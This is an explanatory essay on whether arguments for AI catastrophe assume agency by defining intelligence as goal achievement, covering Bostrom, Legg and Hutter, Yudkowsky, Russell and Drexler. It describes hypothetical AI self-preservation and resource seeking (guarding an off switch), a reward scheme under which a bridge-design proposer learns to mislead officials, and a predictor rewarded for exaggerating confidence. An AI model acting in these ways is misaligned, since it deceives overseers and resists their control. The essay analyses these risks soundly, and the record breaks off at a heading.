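# Do arguments for AI catastrophe assume agency by defining intelligence as goal achievement?

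## What the argument for AI catastrophe claims, and what the charge against it is

The argument for AI catastrophe concludes that artificial intelligence (AI) much more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future from humans. Its roots go back at least to 1965, when the statistician I. J. Good wrote that a machine better than people at every intellectual activity would also be better at designing machines, and would set off an "intelligence explosion". Some defenders today consider the danger close to certain. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a California nonprofit that has worked on the problem for two decades. In *The Problem*, MIRI's current case, published in 2025, its research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

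Critics charge that the argument for AI catastrophe works only because its defenders define "intelligence" as the ability to achieve goals. On that definition, a very intelligent system is already an agent with goals, so defenders have not had to give evidence that very capable AI would have goals. Whether this charge succeeds depends on what the argument claims and on which of several different logical faults the critic has in mind.

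### The argument in four steps

1. AI systems far more capable than people in nearly every domain are feasible.
2. Among possible agents, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal (the orthogonality thesis).
3. Agents with very different final goals would find many of the same means useful, power above all (instrumental convergence).
4. So a very capable AI may disempower humanity.

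The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the second and third steps their standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues because doing so helps it achieve a final goal.

The board game Go illustrates the feasibility step. MIRI recounts that in three days the program AlphaGo Zero went from knowing nothing about Go to playing better than any human, without access to human games. Go has fixed rules and a small board, so the case shows only that human skill is not a natural limit for machines. The claim that the same will happen in nearly every domain needs separate evidence.

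Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that high intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, even one as seemingly pointless as calculating the decimals of pi. He argues that means-ends reasoning can serve any end, so a machine that is very good at it need not turn to a goal that people would find more worthwhile. He allows small exceptions, such as a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns logical possibility, and engineers might still find it very hard to install a goal of their choice. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, distinguishes this claim from another that people tend to confuse with it, that high intelligence is about as likely to come with one motivation as with any other. Bostrom's thesis undercuts the hope that intelligence guarantees wisdom, but it assigns no probability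 to any motivation. He also remarks that a pi-calculator would probably be easier to build than a benevolent machine, but that is a separate claim.

*Instrumental Convergence*, a page of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, illustrates the concept with drivers, who have many different destinations but nearly all have to stop for fuel at some point. Bostrom's list of convergent means includes self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming smarter, better technology and more resources. The pi machine could use more computers, and it would have some reason to get rid of anyone who might switch it off. A modest goal does not obviously remove these incentives. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it can keep acquiring resources to recheck the count, as long as it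 has no better use for them. He also names conditions that weaken these incentives, such as the presence of similarly powerful rivals who already hold the resources.

The conclusion covers permanent disempowerment as well as extinction. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent disempowerment as humanity's permanent loss of meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilization and of any realistic way to regain it. People might still be alive, and even prosperous, under those conditions. The paper also treats power-seeking as conditional. Control over resources might help a system with some objective, but it does not follow that every capable system will seek control.

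Bostrom's derivation contains that condition. His case for self-preservation starts by supposing an agent with a final goal that extends some way into the future. If the agent still exists later, it can act then to make the goal likelier, so it has a reason to go on existing. Its reasons to acquire resources and better technology also depend on having a goal. A system that is not acting to bring about any outcome has no such reasons, so the convergence thesis does not apply to it, however skilled it is. The orthogonality thesis has the same restriction. Bostrom pictures intelligence and goals as the two axes of a graph on which every point is a possible agent, so a system with no final goal has no place on the graph. The four steps therefore move from "AI systems" in the first line to "agents" in the next two without a line that connects them.

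### Capability, agency and goal-directedness

Capability is what a system can do when given a task, regardless of what it does without one. A system is an agent, or has agency, to the degree that it selects actions because of their expected effect on some outcome. Goal-directedness is how consistently a system's behaviour steers toward the same outcome when circumstances change.

Researchers often use "agent" more loosely than this. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) collects seven definitions of an AI agent from computer science. The oldest, from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's 1995 textbook, covers anything that can be viewed as sensing its environment and acting on it, which includes a thermostat. Franklin and Graesser's 1997 definition requires the system to pursue "its own agenda". A 2023 definition by Shavit and colleagues requires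 actions that consistently contribute to goals over an extended period, without anyone having specified the behaviour in advance.

From the seven, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel extracted four dimensions and graded each from 0 to 5. Autonomy is acting without outside direction. Efficacy is causal effect on an environment, weighted by how consequential that environment is. Goal complexity is how elaborate a goal the system can form or pursue, and generality is the range of tasks it can handle. An entity that pursues no goal is, on their account, not an agent. They graded four systems:

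| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (plays Go) | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5 (chat only) | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

These grades are two researchers' judgements about systems that are now old. Still, they show that a system can be higher than another on one dimension and lower on a second. The car acts with less supervision than the language model with tools, but does fewer kinds of thing.

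The goal complexity column measures capability. It rates the goals a system can handle, and one measure Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose for it is the length of the tasks a system can reliably perform, compared with how long people need for the same work. ChatGPT-3.5 scores higher than AlphaGo because it can respond sensibly to many complicated requests, though AlphaGo is surely the more single-minded of the two. Anyone who treats a high score as evidence that a system persistently pursues something is making the inference from capability to agency that the critics object to.

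Stockfish, the leading chess engine, is about as goal-directed as anything people have built, so long as the goal is winning at chess. MIRI treats it as a model case because it switches plans when one is blocked, and nothing an opponent does will make it play less hard. But it can only play chess. Müller and Cannon (2021) point out in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that a chess program has no information about the rest of the world, or even about the constraints on its own workings. MIRI agrees that goal-oriented behaviour is not enough for superintelligence.

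A translation system is nearly the opposite case. In *Book Review: Reframing Superintelligence*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2019) describes a future Google Translate that outdoes every human translator, works in hundreds of languages and copes with multilingual puns, but is still a translation app with no wish to take over the world. It would produce text that fits the input, without choosing that text for the effects it will have once somebody reads it. Even if we say it has the "goal" of translating accurately, that goal gives it no reason to acquire money or to stay switched on.

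A coding agent is harder to classify. It is a language model inside a software loop that lets it read files, edit them and run tests. When a test fails it tries another fix, so it selects actions for their effect on an outcome, and it keeps doing so until the task ends. The same model does much less of this when it answers one question in a chat window. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out more generally that a single model's profile can vary hugely with the tools and surroundings developers give it. A model's intelligence therefore does not by itself determine how much of an agent the finished product is. We have to observe such systems to find out whether their goal-directed behavior stays within the task.

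Even if a system is an agent, it can be more or less goal-directed. *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents*, a summary by the research group AI Impacts, defines goal-directed systems as those that systematically choose actions that make some states of the world more likely than others. Its example of a weakly goal-directed system is a horse. Horses are useful, plausibly more useful than a horse that zealously optimized for something would be, and nobody worries that they will seize power. How much goal-directedness the convergence step needs is an open question that no definition of "agent" settles.

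### The charge and the faults it may allege

Critics have made the charge in several forms. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, objected that studies of superintelligence typically cast AI as the mind of a rational, utility-directed agent. Four years later, in *"Reframing Superintelligence" + LLMs + 4 years*, he said he was objecting to equating superintelligent-level AI with a superintelligent agent, and did not mean to dismiss the risks from agents. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, reject the picture of AI as something like a separate species, highly autonomous and potentially superintelligent. Müller and Cannon argue that the premises need two different notions of intelligence. The best-known formal definition of intelligence, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, invites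 such complaints because it presupposes an agent. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) gives it in words as a measure of "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

These critics are not all alleging the same mistake. An argument can suffer from any of three faults without the other two.

The argument has an **unstated premise** if it needs a claim such as "some very capable AI systems will act on long-range final goals" and its author has not written it down. To show this, a critic describes a situation in which every stated step is true and the conclusion is false, such as a world where translation software is the only superhuman AI that will ever exist. The critic must also check that the author doesn't assert the missing claim elsewhere. This is the mildest of the faults, since the author can add the claim and everyone can then ask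 whether it is true.

An argument for AI catastrophe may state openly that AI will have goals, but support that claim only with its definition of intelligence. To test for this, a reader can replace "intelligent" with "capable" throughout and check whether any reason to expect goals remains. If the author can still point to how developers train systems, or to what customers pay for, the definition was harmless; otherwise, the whole case rested on it. The fault also shows in how a defender handles counterexamples. When presented with a superhuman translator that has no aims, the defender says that it isn't really intelligent because it has no aims, or that translating well is its aim.

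An argument equivocates when it uses one word in two senses, and this makes it invalid even if each premise is true as its author meant it. To show that an argument equivocates, a critic marks each occurrence of the word with the meaning that makes its premise true, then shows that no single meaning makes all the premises true. Müller and Cannon do this with subscripts, one for general intelligence and one for instrumental intelligence. "Goal" can also be used in two senses. If translating well counts as a goal, then every competent system has goals, but goals of that sort give a system no reason to seek power. Adding a premise about agency does not by itself remove the equivocation, because the new premise may contain the same ambiguous word.

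In his paper, Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, which a system could have without any final goal of its own. His subtitle limits the subject to "advanced artificial agents", and his abstract refers to dangers in building "such an agent". Read this way, the two theses are claims about what agents would be like if somebody built them, and they don't beg the question. But his conclusions move from "agents" to "a superintelligence" without comment. A reader who takes "a superintelligence" to cover all very capable AI is assuming that all such AI would be agents, which the paper never argues.

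Defenders of the argument have four replies. The first is that agency is a stated premise. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, lists "agentic planning" (making and executing plans based on a model of the world) as a separate condition, and AI Impacts and MIRI give goal-directedness its own numbered step. The second appeals to coherence theorems, which show that choices meeting certain consistency conditions can be represented as maximizing expected utility, the average value of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. The third is that training produces goals, because selecting systems for success at tasks tends to select systems that pursue something. The fourth is that companies will build agents because agents are worth more to them than tools. Everitt and colleagues had already found this worry in the work of Bostrom and the essayist Gwern Branwen.

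## Definitions that measure intelligence by goals achieved

The most common definitions of intelligence in writing about AI risk measure how well a system achieves goals, and they often leave unclear whose goals those are. These definitions make it possible to infer agency from the word "intelligence", which nobody could do if researchers used it to mean something like memory or skill with abstract ideas.

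### Legg and Hutter's formula

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from ten definitions by psychologists. Only Robert Sternberg's uses the word "goals". In the others, intelligence involves judgement, adapting to new situations or, in one case, profiting by experience. Legg and Hutter noticed that these definitions tie intelligence to some kind of success, reasoned that success implies an objective, and wrote their own definition: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

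Success implies a standard, but the standard can be someone else's. A pocket calculator gets sums right or wrong by the rules of arithmetic, and nobody thinks it wants to get them right. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective to apply its intelligence to. They exclude that case because such intelligence would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. Those are good reasons to leave it out of a measure of intelligence, but they don't show that intelligent things have goals.

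To turn the sentence into mathematics, Legg and Hutter model an agent interacting with an environment. In each turn, the agent sends an action, and the environment sends back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. In their simplest example, someone tosses two coins and the player guesses how many will land heads. A correct guess wins the coins. With fair coins, the best policy is to always guess "one", which is right half the time. If wrong guesses won the coins instead, the player should always guess "zero", which is wrong three times out of four. The payout rule determines the goal of the game, so Legg and Hutter write that the environment implicitly defines the goal.

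They admit this is a simplification. In people the reward is internal, like the pain of touching something hot, and a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the world and rewards the agent. But they can't give the agent full control of its own rewards, because it could then get a perfect score by giving itself the maximum reward.

The formula adds up an agent's performance over all environments:

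Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), for every environment μ in E

- π is the agent. Formally it is only a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for each possible next action. A person pressing buttons on a keyboard qualifies.
- μ is one environment, and E is the set of all environments that follow computable rules and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect to collect in that environment.
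- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment in the total. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
- Υ(π) is the agent's universal intelligence.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 bit and 3 bits, and a system could expect rewards of 0.9 in the simple one and 0.4 in the complex one. The weights are 1/2 and 1/8, so the score is 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. Another system that expects 0.4 in the simple environment and 0.9 in the complex one scores 0.20 + 0.11, or about 0.31, although its average reward is the same. Legg and Hutter weight simple environments more heavily because they want agents that prefer simple explanations to do better on average. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue therefore scores very low, because chess is a complex environment with little weight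 and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. A crude program that just keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards in the past gets a higher score.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects the appeal to simplicity behind these weights. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts the choice of reference machine, which is roughly the programming language used to measure program length. In the toy case, a language that made the first environment 3 bits long and the second 1 bit would swap the two systems' scores. Nobody can compute K exactly, so any practical test could only approximate Υ. These problems with the weights are real, but goals enter the formula through V, which doesn't depend on anything inside the system.

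### Why a lookup table scores as well as a planner

Legg and Hutter use a playground slide to distinguish shortsighted agents from farsighted ones. An agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a small reward each turn, or climb, which gives no reward. After climbing, it slides down and receives a much bigger reward. A planner estimates the rewards two turns ahead and climbs.

Now suppose somebody writes down what the planner would do after every history it could meet, and builds a machine that only looks up the answer. At the bottom of the slide, the machine finds the entry "climb" without estimating anything. In the formula, π is just a rule from histories to actions, and the planner and the table have the same rule. Their expected reward is therefore the same in every environment, so they have exactly the same Υ. They still differ in agency, because only the planner selects actions because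 of their expected effects.

The philosopher Ned Block had used a giant table of this kind as an objection to the Turing test, which judges a machine by whether people can tell its conversation from a human's. Legg and Hutter accept that such a table could count as intelligent by their own measure, because they "simply do not care" how a machine gets its results as long as it can solve a huge range of problems.

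A defender of the argument for catastrophe can answer that nobody could build such a table, so a real system with a high score has to work out its actions somehow, and planning is an obvious way to do it. That seems plausible, but it is a claim about engineering that isn't part of the definition.

Critics can point out that the highest possible score belongs to AIXI, a theoretical agent that always picks the action with the greatest expected future reward. So at the top of this scale, behaving like a reward maximizer is part of what "intelligent" means. But AIXI follows whatever reward signal its environment sends. Its high score doesn't imply a preference about the world that would persist if the signal changed, such as wanting more paperclips whether or not anyone rewards them.

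### Optimization power needs a preference ordering

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, measures how small a target a process hits. Rank all the possible outcomes by some preference ordering, then count how many rank at least as high as the one that came about. If the outcomes are equally likely to begin with, the optimization power in bits is

log₂(number of possible outcomes ÷ number that rank at least as high as the one reached)

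If a system reaches the fourth best of 1,024 equally likely outcomes, four outcomes are at least as good as the result, counting the result itself, so the system scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 4) = 8 bits. If the ordering is reversed, the same behavior produces the fourth worst outcome. Now 1,021 outcomes are at least as good, and the score is log₂(1,024 ÷ 1,021), or about 0.004 bits.

Yudkowsky treats the ordering as an input that the calculation requires. He also doesn't equate raw bits with intelligence, which he defines as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Readers of *Measuring Optimization Power* gave examples that show why the two differ. In one, a village idiot learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account and can then bring about far more than Einstein could. In another, an AI's only goal is that a certain coin won't land heads on its next toss. Even if the AI vaporizes the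 coin and then encloses the sun in machinery to power endless checks that the coin is gone, it can't score much more than one bit, so the score doesn't reliably track danger.

A user often supplies the ordering. In *What Is an Intelligent System?*, Molina (2026) gives the example of a self-driving car whose passenger names the destination. We can then grade the car by how quickly and safely it gets there.

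An observer can also supply an ordering that plays no role in the system. One reader of Yudkowsky's post raised the principle of least action, a rule in physics that uses a quantity called the action to determine the path a moving body takes. If paths are ranked by how small their action is, planets consistently follow better paths than a person could find. The reader asked whether the principle was therefore "infinitely intelligent". The planets do very well on an ordering that a physicist wrote down, but nobody concludes from this that they want anything.

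The remaining possibility is that the ordering is the system's own, in the sense that the system uses it to choose its actions. A user may have supplied it. Once the car's planner uses the passenger's destination to choose turns, the car has that goal for the length of the trip. So who first chose the ordering matters less to the charge that these arguments assume agency than whether the system uses it, and for how long.

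It is tempting to skip all this and read the ordering off the system's behaviour. Whatever happened, assume that the system wanted it most. Then exactly one outcome ranks as high as the one reached, and the system scores log₂(1,024 ÷ 1), or 10 bits, the maximum. But this works for a rock as well as for a chess champion. It makes everything a perfect optimizer, so it can't tell us which things have goals. (Utility functions, which assign a number to each outcome, invite the same trick.)

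Yudkowsky recognized this problem and asked how we know that a mind didn't want the exact random-looking pattern that a coin produced over 30 flips. His answer is that talk of a mind and its preferences has to shorten our description of what we observe. Spelling out the pattern that the mind supposedly wanted takes 30 bits, the same as spelling out the flips without mentioning a mind. A coin that always lands heads also fails the test, because "always heads" is already as short as a description gets. A chess engine passes because we can't predict its moves but can predict that it will win, so by saying "it is trying to win" we convey something that we couldn't easily say otherwise.

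This is a good test, and it means future behaviour could show that we were wrong to attribute a goal to a system. But the superhuman translator seems to pass it too. We can't predict which French sentence it will produce, but we can predict that the translation will be accurate. Since a goal of translating well gives it no reason to seek power, passing the test isn't enough for instrumental convergence to apply.

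### Prediction and steering

In their 2025 book, Yudkowsky and Soares divide the work of intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. The columnist Rahul Matthan (2025), in *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, summarizes predicting as guessing accurately what will happen, and steering as carrying out actions that lead to a chosen outcome. *More on Intelligence as Prediction and Steering*, in the book's online supplement, compares intelligence to an engine. A rocket engine and a hamster's muscles have little in common inside, but both turn other kinds of energy into motion. Likewise, anything that predicts and steers counts as intelligent, whatever is inside it.

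Predictions have a common standard, since anyone can check them against what happens, but they must be scored carefully. Suppose an AI thinks an event is 80% likely, and its trainers reward it in proportion to the probability it gave the actual outcome. Its reward averages 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 if it honestly reports 80%, but 0.8 if it claims 100%, so it learns to exaggerate. (Yudkowsky and Soares give 0.64 for the honest answer, which leaves out the second term, but exaggerating still scores higher.) Scoring by the logarithm of the probability removes this incentive. Good predictors with the same information therefore tend to converge on the same answers.

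Steering has no such common standard. Yudkowsky and Soares call the destination a "free parameter" because two equally skilled generals can want opposite things. If Bob likes pineapple on pizza and Alice hates it, ending up with a pineapple pizza counts as good steering by Bob and bad steering by Alice. Their preferences rank the outcomes in opposite orders, as in the earlier example with 1,024 outcomes.

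Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*, a review of the book, accuses Yudkowsky and Soares of smuggling their conclusion into the definition of intelligence. The charge is partly right. If intelligence includes steering, then a superintelligence steers by definition, and anyone who predicts that companies will build one is predicting more than a system that is very good at answering questions. But the definition doesn't specify what the system steers toward, so it doesn't establish that the system will want something bad for people. Yudkowsky and Soares also give a reason, separate from the definition, to think that a pure predictor would have to steer. They argue that superhuman prediction sometimes requires designing experiments and changing the plan partway through, for example on finding that stronger magnets are needed. They count even choosing what to think about next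 as a kind of steering.

That argument may well hold for a system doing original physics. It is weaker for another of their examples, a system that forecasts the next frame from a webcam pointed at the sky. Steering toward a good forecast also involves much less than steering toward some lasting state of the world.

### Russell's objectives and Bostrom's means-ends reasoning

Stuart Russell, in *Human Compatible* (2019), calls machines "intelligent to the extent that their actions can be expected to achieve their objectives". The second "their" attributes the objectives to the machines. According to the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger (2022), Russell traces this idea to the 1950s, when AI researchers applied to machines a notion of rational action meant for humans. Machines don't come with objectives as humans do, so people have to supply them. Russell calls this way of building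 machines the standard model.

He is also one of its critics. In a New York Times article that The Lowdown Blog (2019) reposted, he describes people feeding objectives into machines, "and off they go". He would rather have machines whose actions can be expected to achieve *our* objectives. Russell's definition does presuppose that the system pursues a goal, but he is open about the fact that people supply it. The presupposition describes how engineers work, and one can check whether it fits a particular system.

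Bostrom uses the term "intelligence" more loosely. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines a superintelligence as any intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains ...", but for the orthogonality thesis he returns to his 2012 paper's definition of intelligence as means-ends skill. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, identifies three conceptions of intelligence in the book: the ability to do most or all of the cognitive tasks that humans can do, a single measurable quantity of general mental effectiveness, and means-ends skill. The post describes Bostrom's failure to discuss the definition properly as the biggest problem with his argument.

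The looseness may do little damage. An intellect that outperformed people in virtually every domain would presumably outperform them at planning, so the first conception largely implies the third, though Bostrom allows in his paper that an agent could be superintelligent without full instrumental rationality in every domain. Neither conception supplies an end. Means-ends reasoning needs one, but the reasoner need not want it, just as a travel agent can plan an excellent trip to a place she has no wish to see.

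### Definitions without goals

The computer scientist François Chollet, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), defines intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", meaning how much skill a system gains at unfamiliar tasks, given the knowledge its makers built in and the practice it has had. Legg and Hutter quote a similar, older phrase from the psychologist Herbert Woodrow, "the capacity to acquire capacity". The giant lookup table does badly on Chollet's definition because its makers supplied every answer and it learned none of them. Measuring a gain in skill still requires scoring the tasks, but the system doesn't need to have a high score as its own goal.

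Intelligence can also be measured formally without goals of the Legg-Hutter kind. In José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test, the test-taker gives the next item in a sequence such as a, d, g, j (the answer is m), and the questions are graded by their complexity. The test uses much the same mathematics as Υ, and the main difference is that the test-taker's answers don't affect what it sees next. Legg and Hutter consider this a defect, because succeeding in the real world takes more than being "an insightful spectator". Others can still reasonably choose to measure insight rather than action.

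Definitions of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with something like the breadth of human ability, are often based on performance on tasks. Everitt and colleagues call a system an AGI if it equals or exceeds human intelligence "in a wide variety of cognitive tasks". Marvin Minsky's "ability to solve hard problems" is similar. Drexler also finds goal-achievement definitions too narrow. How much agency a task-based definition assumes depends on the tasks, since running a company for a year might require a lasting aim, while translating a contract does not.

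### Which definitions give the system a goal

The clearest example of a definition that assumes agency comes from James Albus, a robotics engineer. In 1991 he defined intelligence as the ability to act appropriately in an uncertain environment, and counted as success whatever serves "the system's ultimate goal". By this definition, a system without an ultimate goal can't be intelligent. Most of the definitions that risk researchers use require less.

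| Definition | Does it presuppose a goal? | Must the system itself have one? |
|---|---|---|
| Albus | Yes | Yes, an ultimate goal |
| Russell | Yes | Yes, though people supply it |
| Steering (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Yes, a destination | Yes, while it is steering |
| Legg and Hutter's formula | Yes, as a reward signal | No |
| Optimization power | Yes, as a preference ordering | No, unless the ordering is the system's own |
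| Means-ends reasoning (Bostrom) | Yes, an end to plan for | No, the end can be someone else's |
| Cognitive performance (Bostrom) | No, only a human benchmark | No |
| Prediction (Yudkowsky and Soares) | No, only facts to check against | No |
| Chollet | No, only scored tasks | No |

Authors sometimes start from a definition in the lower part of this table and then write as if they had used one from the top. Everitt and colleagues adopt Legg and Hutter's definition, then explain that a more intelligent agent will have more control over the parts of its environment that relate to "its goals". If two agents with conflicting goals share a world, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. This is their link between intelligence and risk. But the goals in this argument belong to the agent, which keeps them in any environment, whereas the reward in Legg and Hutter's formula comes from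 the environment.

Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) also adopt Legg and Hutter's definition, and suggest calling it the "optimization power" concept of intelligence. They say that a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world "according to its preferences", and that chess programs already do so. But a chess program has, at most, preferences about chess positions. They still need a reason to expect a machine with preferences about everything else, and the definition doesn't provide one.

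## Drexler's case that intelligence does not imply an agent

In his 2019 report, Drexler describes what superhuman AI might look like, without assuming that it has preferences about the world. He defines a service as a task that an AI system performs for a client, and argues that a large enough collection of AI services could do everything people want from a superintelligence, so nobody would need to build a general agent. Three of the report's forty sections deal closely with how people think about intelligence, and he makes a quite different criticism in each.

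### Learning, competence and minds

In section 2, Drexler criticizes two "standard definitions" of superintelligence, Good's "ultraintelligent machine" and Bostrom's 2014 definition. Both measure intelligence by competence and neither mentions goals, so he is not attacking goal-achievement definitions here. He objects that competence is only half of what we mean by "intelligence". We call a child intelligent because of how well she learns, and an expert intelligent because of what she can already do. If a drug stopped the expert from forming new long-term memories, she could still solve hard problems, and we would still call her intelligent.

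Learning and competence go together in people, but software developers routinely separate them. A developer can train a model, freeze it and ship copies that never change, then pool data from thousands of those copies to train a better model and release it as an update. Drexler thinks that people who overlook this will picture a superintelligence as something that keeps changing as it works and is therefore hard to predict. That is a reasonable point about safety, but it has little to do with agency, since a missile with fixed software still steers toward its target. Section 2 therefore doesn't support the charge that arguments for catastrophe assume agency by how they define intelligence.

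Section 5 comes much closer to making that charge. The rational-agent model began as an idealized picture of a human decision maker. People who use it to study AI leave out human values and limits, but according to Drexler they keep the mind's role of guiding one individual's decisions. The agent's decision process fills what he calls a "mind-shaped slot". His example is Bostrom, who warns against anthropomorphism by asking readers to imagine human minds as a tiny cluster in the vast space of possible minds. Drexler answers that minds are themselves a tiny cluster in the space of possible intelligent systems.

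To show what else that space might contain, he imagines a coordinated pool of AI resources that does theoretical physics and biomedical research, designs spacecraft, discusses its work in ordinary conversation and develops better AI. Most people would call that general, high-level AI. He argues that none of these tasks differs fundamentally from translating or driving, and people don't usually think of translation software as a mind. He also lists features that writers on AI often assume an advanced system will have. These include existing continuously as an individual, learning from its own experience and pursuing goals in the world, all of which are necessary for animals but optional for software.

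The history of the rational-agent model may explain how a mistaken assumption got into the field, but it doesn't show that the assumption is mistaken. People could have borrowed the model from studies of human choice and still be right that advanced AI will fit it. Drexler concedes that others have argued "persuasively" that mind-like superintelligence is an attractor, meaning that AI development could end up there by design or by accident. He disagrees about how many of the possible paths lead there, and the model's history can't settle that question.

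### Orthogonality and bounded tasks

Drexler's argument in section 19 is neater because it starts from Bostrom's own premise, the orthogonality thesis. If that thesis is right, a system of any intelligence could have translating one sentence within the next second as its only final goal. Acquiring more computers or guarding its off switch would only make the translation late. So high intelligence alone doesn't lead to the instrumental goals on Bostrom's list.

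Drexler calls Bostrom's arguments "carefully qualified" and points to the condition that an agent's final goals concern the future. He criticizes other people for stretching the conclusion to cover intelligent systems in general.

The argument from orthogonality is valid, but it shows only that a superintelligent system with a small task is possible, not that anyone will build one. Orthogonality equally allows a superintelligent system with an enormous task.

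A task is bounded in the sense Drexler needs only if its limits cover time and resources as well as the result. "Find the best move you can in ten seconds on this computer" would qualify. Drexler recalls AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking in about 1990 that even a machine whose only goal was to play the best possible game of chess could have a reason to convert every resource it could reach into chess-playing hardware. Chess is a narrow subject, but "best possible" sets no limit on how much effort to put into playing it. Bostrom's agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips also has a goal that sets no limit on effort.

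Drexler expects practical tasks to have such limits because delay and computation cost money. Developers who optimize a translation service for both quality and efficiency will remove anything that spends computing power on something other than translation. He therefore expects stronger optimization to make a system more focused on its task, with no computing time left over for planning world domination.

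This works when thinking about the wider world is a waste of effort, as it mostly is for a system with one second to translate a sentence. But if a company gives a system six months and a bank account and tells it to raise profits, acquiring resources and staying switched on would help, so optimizing for profit could strengthen those tendencies. Drexler himself lists money-maximizers among the dangerous things people might build. But he claims that people seldom need to assign a job in that form, because they can divide a big job into bounded tasks.

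### How services could be general without a general agent

A superintelligence is supposed to cope with problems that nobody prepared it for, which a system that only translates can't do. Drexler answers that general intelligence amounts to an ability to develop new capabilities, and that developing a capability can itself be a service. When a client needs something that no existing system can do, development services find out what the client wants, then design, train and test a new system. The services that build it needn't change themselves. Drexler calls the complete collection "comprehensive AI services", or CAIS, and says that "comprehensive" here means effectively the same as "general" in "artificial general intelligence".

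Other development services develop each development service, and they can improve one another, so Drexler describes the apparent regress as "loopy, not infinite".

He applies the same idea to AI research. If progress in AI lets us automate any human task, it lets us automate AI research too, since that consists of human tasks. When he wrote, programs could already search for better neural network designs, though people still had to define what the programs searched through. Drexler expects automation to spread through the rest of the research and speed it up, possibly without any obvious limit. So he accepts something very like Good's intelligence explosion, but without a machine that improves itself. The field already advances through the work of separate groups that design chips, build benchmarks and invent training methods, and automating each of those jobs would leave that division of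 labor in place.

Alexander's *Book Review* plays down this part. In his summary, human researchers would still have to apply the services' insights, and automating every part of AI research would be "a weird idiosyncratic project" that nobody would choose first. But Drexler treats nearly complete automation as the natural result of current trends. His model therefore allows very fast progress, and readers who find it reassuring because they think it implies slow progress have misread it.

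His main worked example is engineering design. He picks it because a good design system would need the abilities that people worry about in a dangerous AI: it would have to model the world, make plans and talk to people. Suppose a city wants a footbridge. Following his scheme, the work might go like this:

1. **Specifying.** A conversational system asks officials what they want. Another system turns their answers into technical requirements, such as the span, the load and the budget.
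2. **Proposing.** Several systems generate designs, simulate them and score them against the requirements.
3. **Criticizing.** Other systems look for faults. One might search for weak joints while another predicts which features residents will dislike.
4. **Choosing.** Officials compare the surviving designs, and either pick one or ask for changes.
5. **Executing.** Construction systems build the chosen bridge on a fixed site with a fixed budget. Data on how the bridge performs then helps developers improve the design systems.

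No system here has the job of improving itself or making the city turn out a certain way. A smarter proposer just produces better bridge designs. Drexler points out that a single superhuman agent would have to do all the same work internally, so imagining one agent hides the steps without making the problem simpler.

Whether the proposer learns to mislead officials depends on how developers reward it. Suppose design A would be worth 10 points to the city if built, and design B would be worth 8. Officials would approve A with probability 0.3 and B with 0.9. If developers reward the proposer for the value of whatever the city builds, A earns 0.3 × 10 = 3 points on average and B earns 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If a misleading sales pitch could raise A's chance of approval to 0.9, A would earn 9, so this reward teaches the proposer to mislead officials. Developers could instead reward it for how good the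 bridge would be *if* the city built it. Then A earns 10 whatever the officials decide, and the proposer gets no extra reward for persuading them.

Drexler uses this distinction to argue that a system can give excellent advice without trying to get people to accept it. Someone still has to estimate the value of unbuilt bridges, and a system might learn to exploit errors in those estimates. He also expects that competition could favor systems whose proposals are merely appealing. But the example does show that a system can plan at a superhuman level without having a stake in which plan is chosen.

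### Whether a system of services acts as one agent

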